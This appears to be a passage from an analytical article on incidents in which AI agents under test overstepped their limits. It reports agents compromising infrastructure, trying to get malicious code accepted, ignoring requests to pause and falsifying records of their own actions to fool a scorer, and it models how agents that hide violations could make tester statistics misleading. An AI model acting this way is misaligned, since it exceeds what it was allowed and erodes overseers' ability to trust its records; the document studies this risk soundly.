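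The tests also made bad behaviour more likely than it would be in ordinary use. Developers and testers had switched off safeguards, and many of the tasks were attacks by design. When OpenAI added the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models became more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in a version of the test. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its agents did.

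A hundredfold reduction in the rate of incidents would be a large improvement, but people use agents far more often than laboratories test them. If ordinary use involves a thousand times as many tasks, it would still produce ten times as many incidents. Laboratories also keep full records and have experts who can read them, whereas someone who asks an agent for health statistics will probably look only at the statistics. Even OpenAI, which was using the Medicare agent, took weeks to notice.

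Limits on the agents' ability also explain some of the good outcomes. One agent could not persuade the maintainer to accept the malicious code. OpenAI found that agents at Hugging Face interfered with one another's work and ignored requests to pause. A more capable system might avoid both mistakes.

METR found that the agents had also researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained successful falsifications. These were all small and aimed at the scorer rather than at investigators, but investigators rely on the same records. If later agents become good at falsifying them, people will lose the tool that brought most of these incidents to light.

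One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident "a major warning shot" and suggests that it might be the last. Several more warnings may well arrive in time, but the suggestion is reasonable in one respect, because a warning is useful only if people notice it.

What the agents did also doesn't fully show what they would have done in other circumstances. After the incident, METR called for independent investigations into the causes of such behaviour. According to The Decoder, one question METR wants answered is whether an agent would have been willing to go further in different circumstances. The agents at Hugging Face took little of value, perhaps because little there was relevant to the scorer. If the answer they wanted had been on a hospital's computers, the same behaviour could have done much more damage.

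These cases put no bound on the risk of catastrophe, because none of these agents is known to have been able to cause one. Ten thousand more harmless runs by similar agents would only improve the estimate of how often they do minor damage.

### What a change in the rate would show

A better record would come from running successive models on the same tasks, with the same instructions and safeguards, and counting attempts separately from completed harm. Testers need about 430 independent runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate from 10% to 5%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700 runs of each model. The UK incident involved 122 runs spread over seven models.

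A rise in the rate of attempts from one model to the next under these conditions would be evidence against the track-record argument. It would suggest that whatever restraint agents have learned from people weakens as the agents become more capable, or that developers' training is eroding it. A rise across real deployments would be harder to interpret, because people give better agents harder tasks, and agents seem more likely to overstep when a task is long or impossible.

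A flat rate would be less reassuring than it sounds. The expected harm from side effects is

$$\text{expected harm} = N \times r \times h$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks, $r$ is the share of tasks that cause a side effect, and $h$ is the average harm when one occurs. With $r$ constant, harm grows in proportion to use. It grows faster still if more capable agents do more damage each time, as they probably would with wider access to files, money and machines.

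Harm can grow even as the rate falls. If $r$ fell from 1% to 0.1% while the number of tasks rose from one million to a hundred million, side effects would rise from 10,000 to 100,000. Still, a steady fall in attempts over several generations would be the best available evidence that developers can train restraint into more capable systems. It would support the premise that superhuman optimisers will resemble people in this respect.

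That support would depend on testers catching the same share of violations each time. Suppose one model oversteps in 1% of runs, and testers catch 80% of the cases and record a rate of 0.8%. The next model oversteps in 1.5% of runs but hides its actions better, so testers catch only 40%. They would record 0.6% and conclude that violations had become rarer. One way to measure the share testers catch is to plant known violations among the transcripts, although these may be easier to spot than ones an agent is trying to hide.
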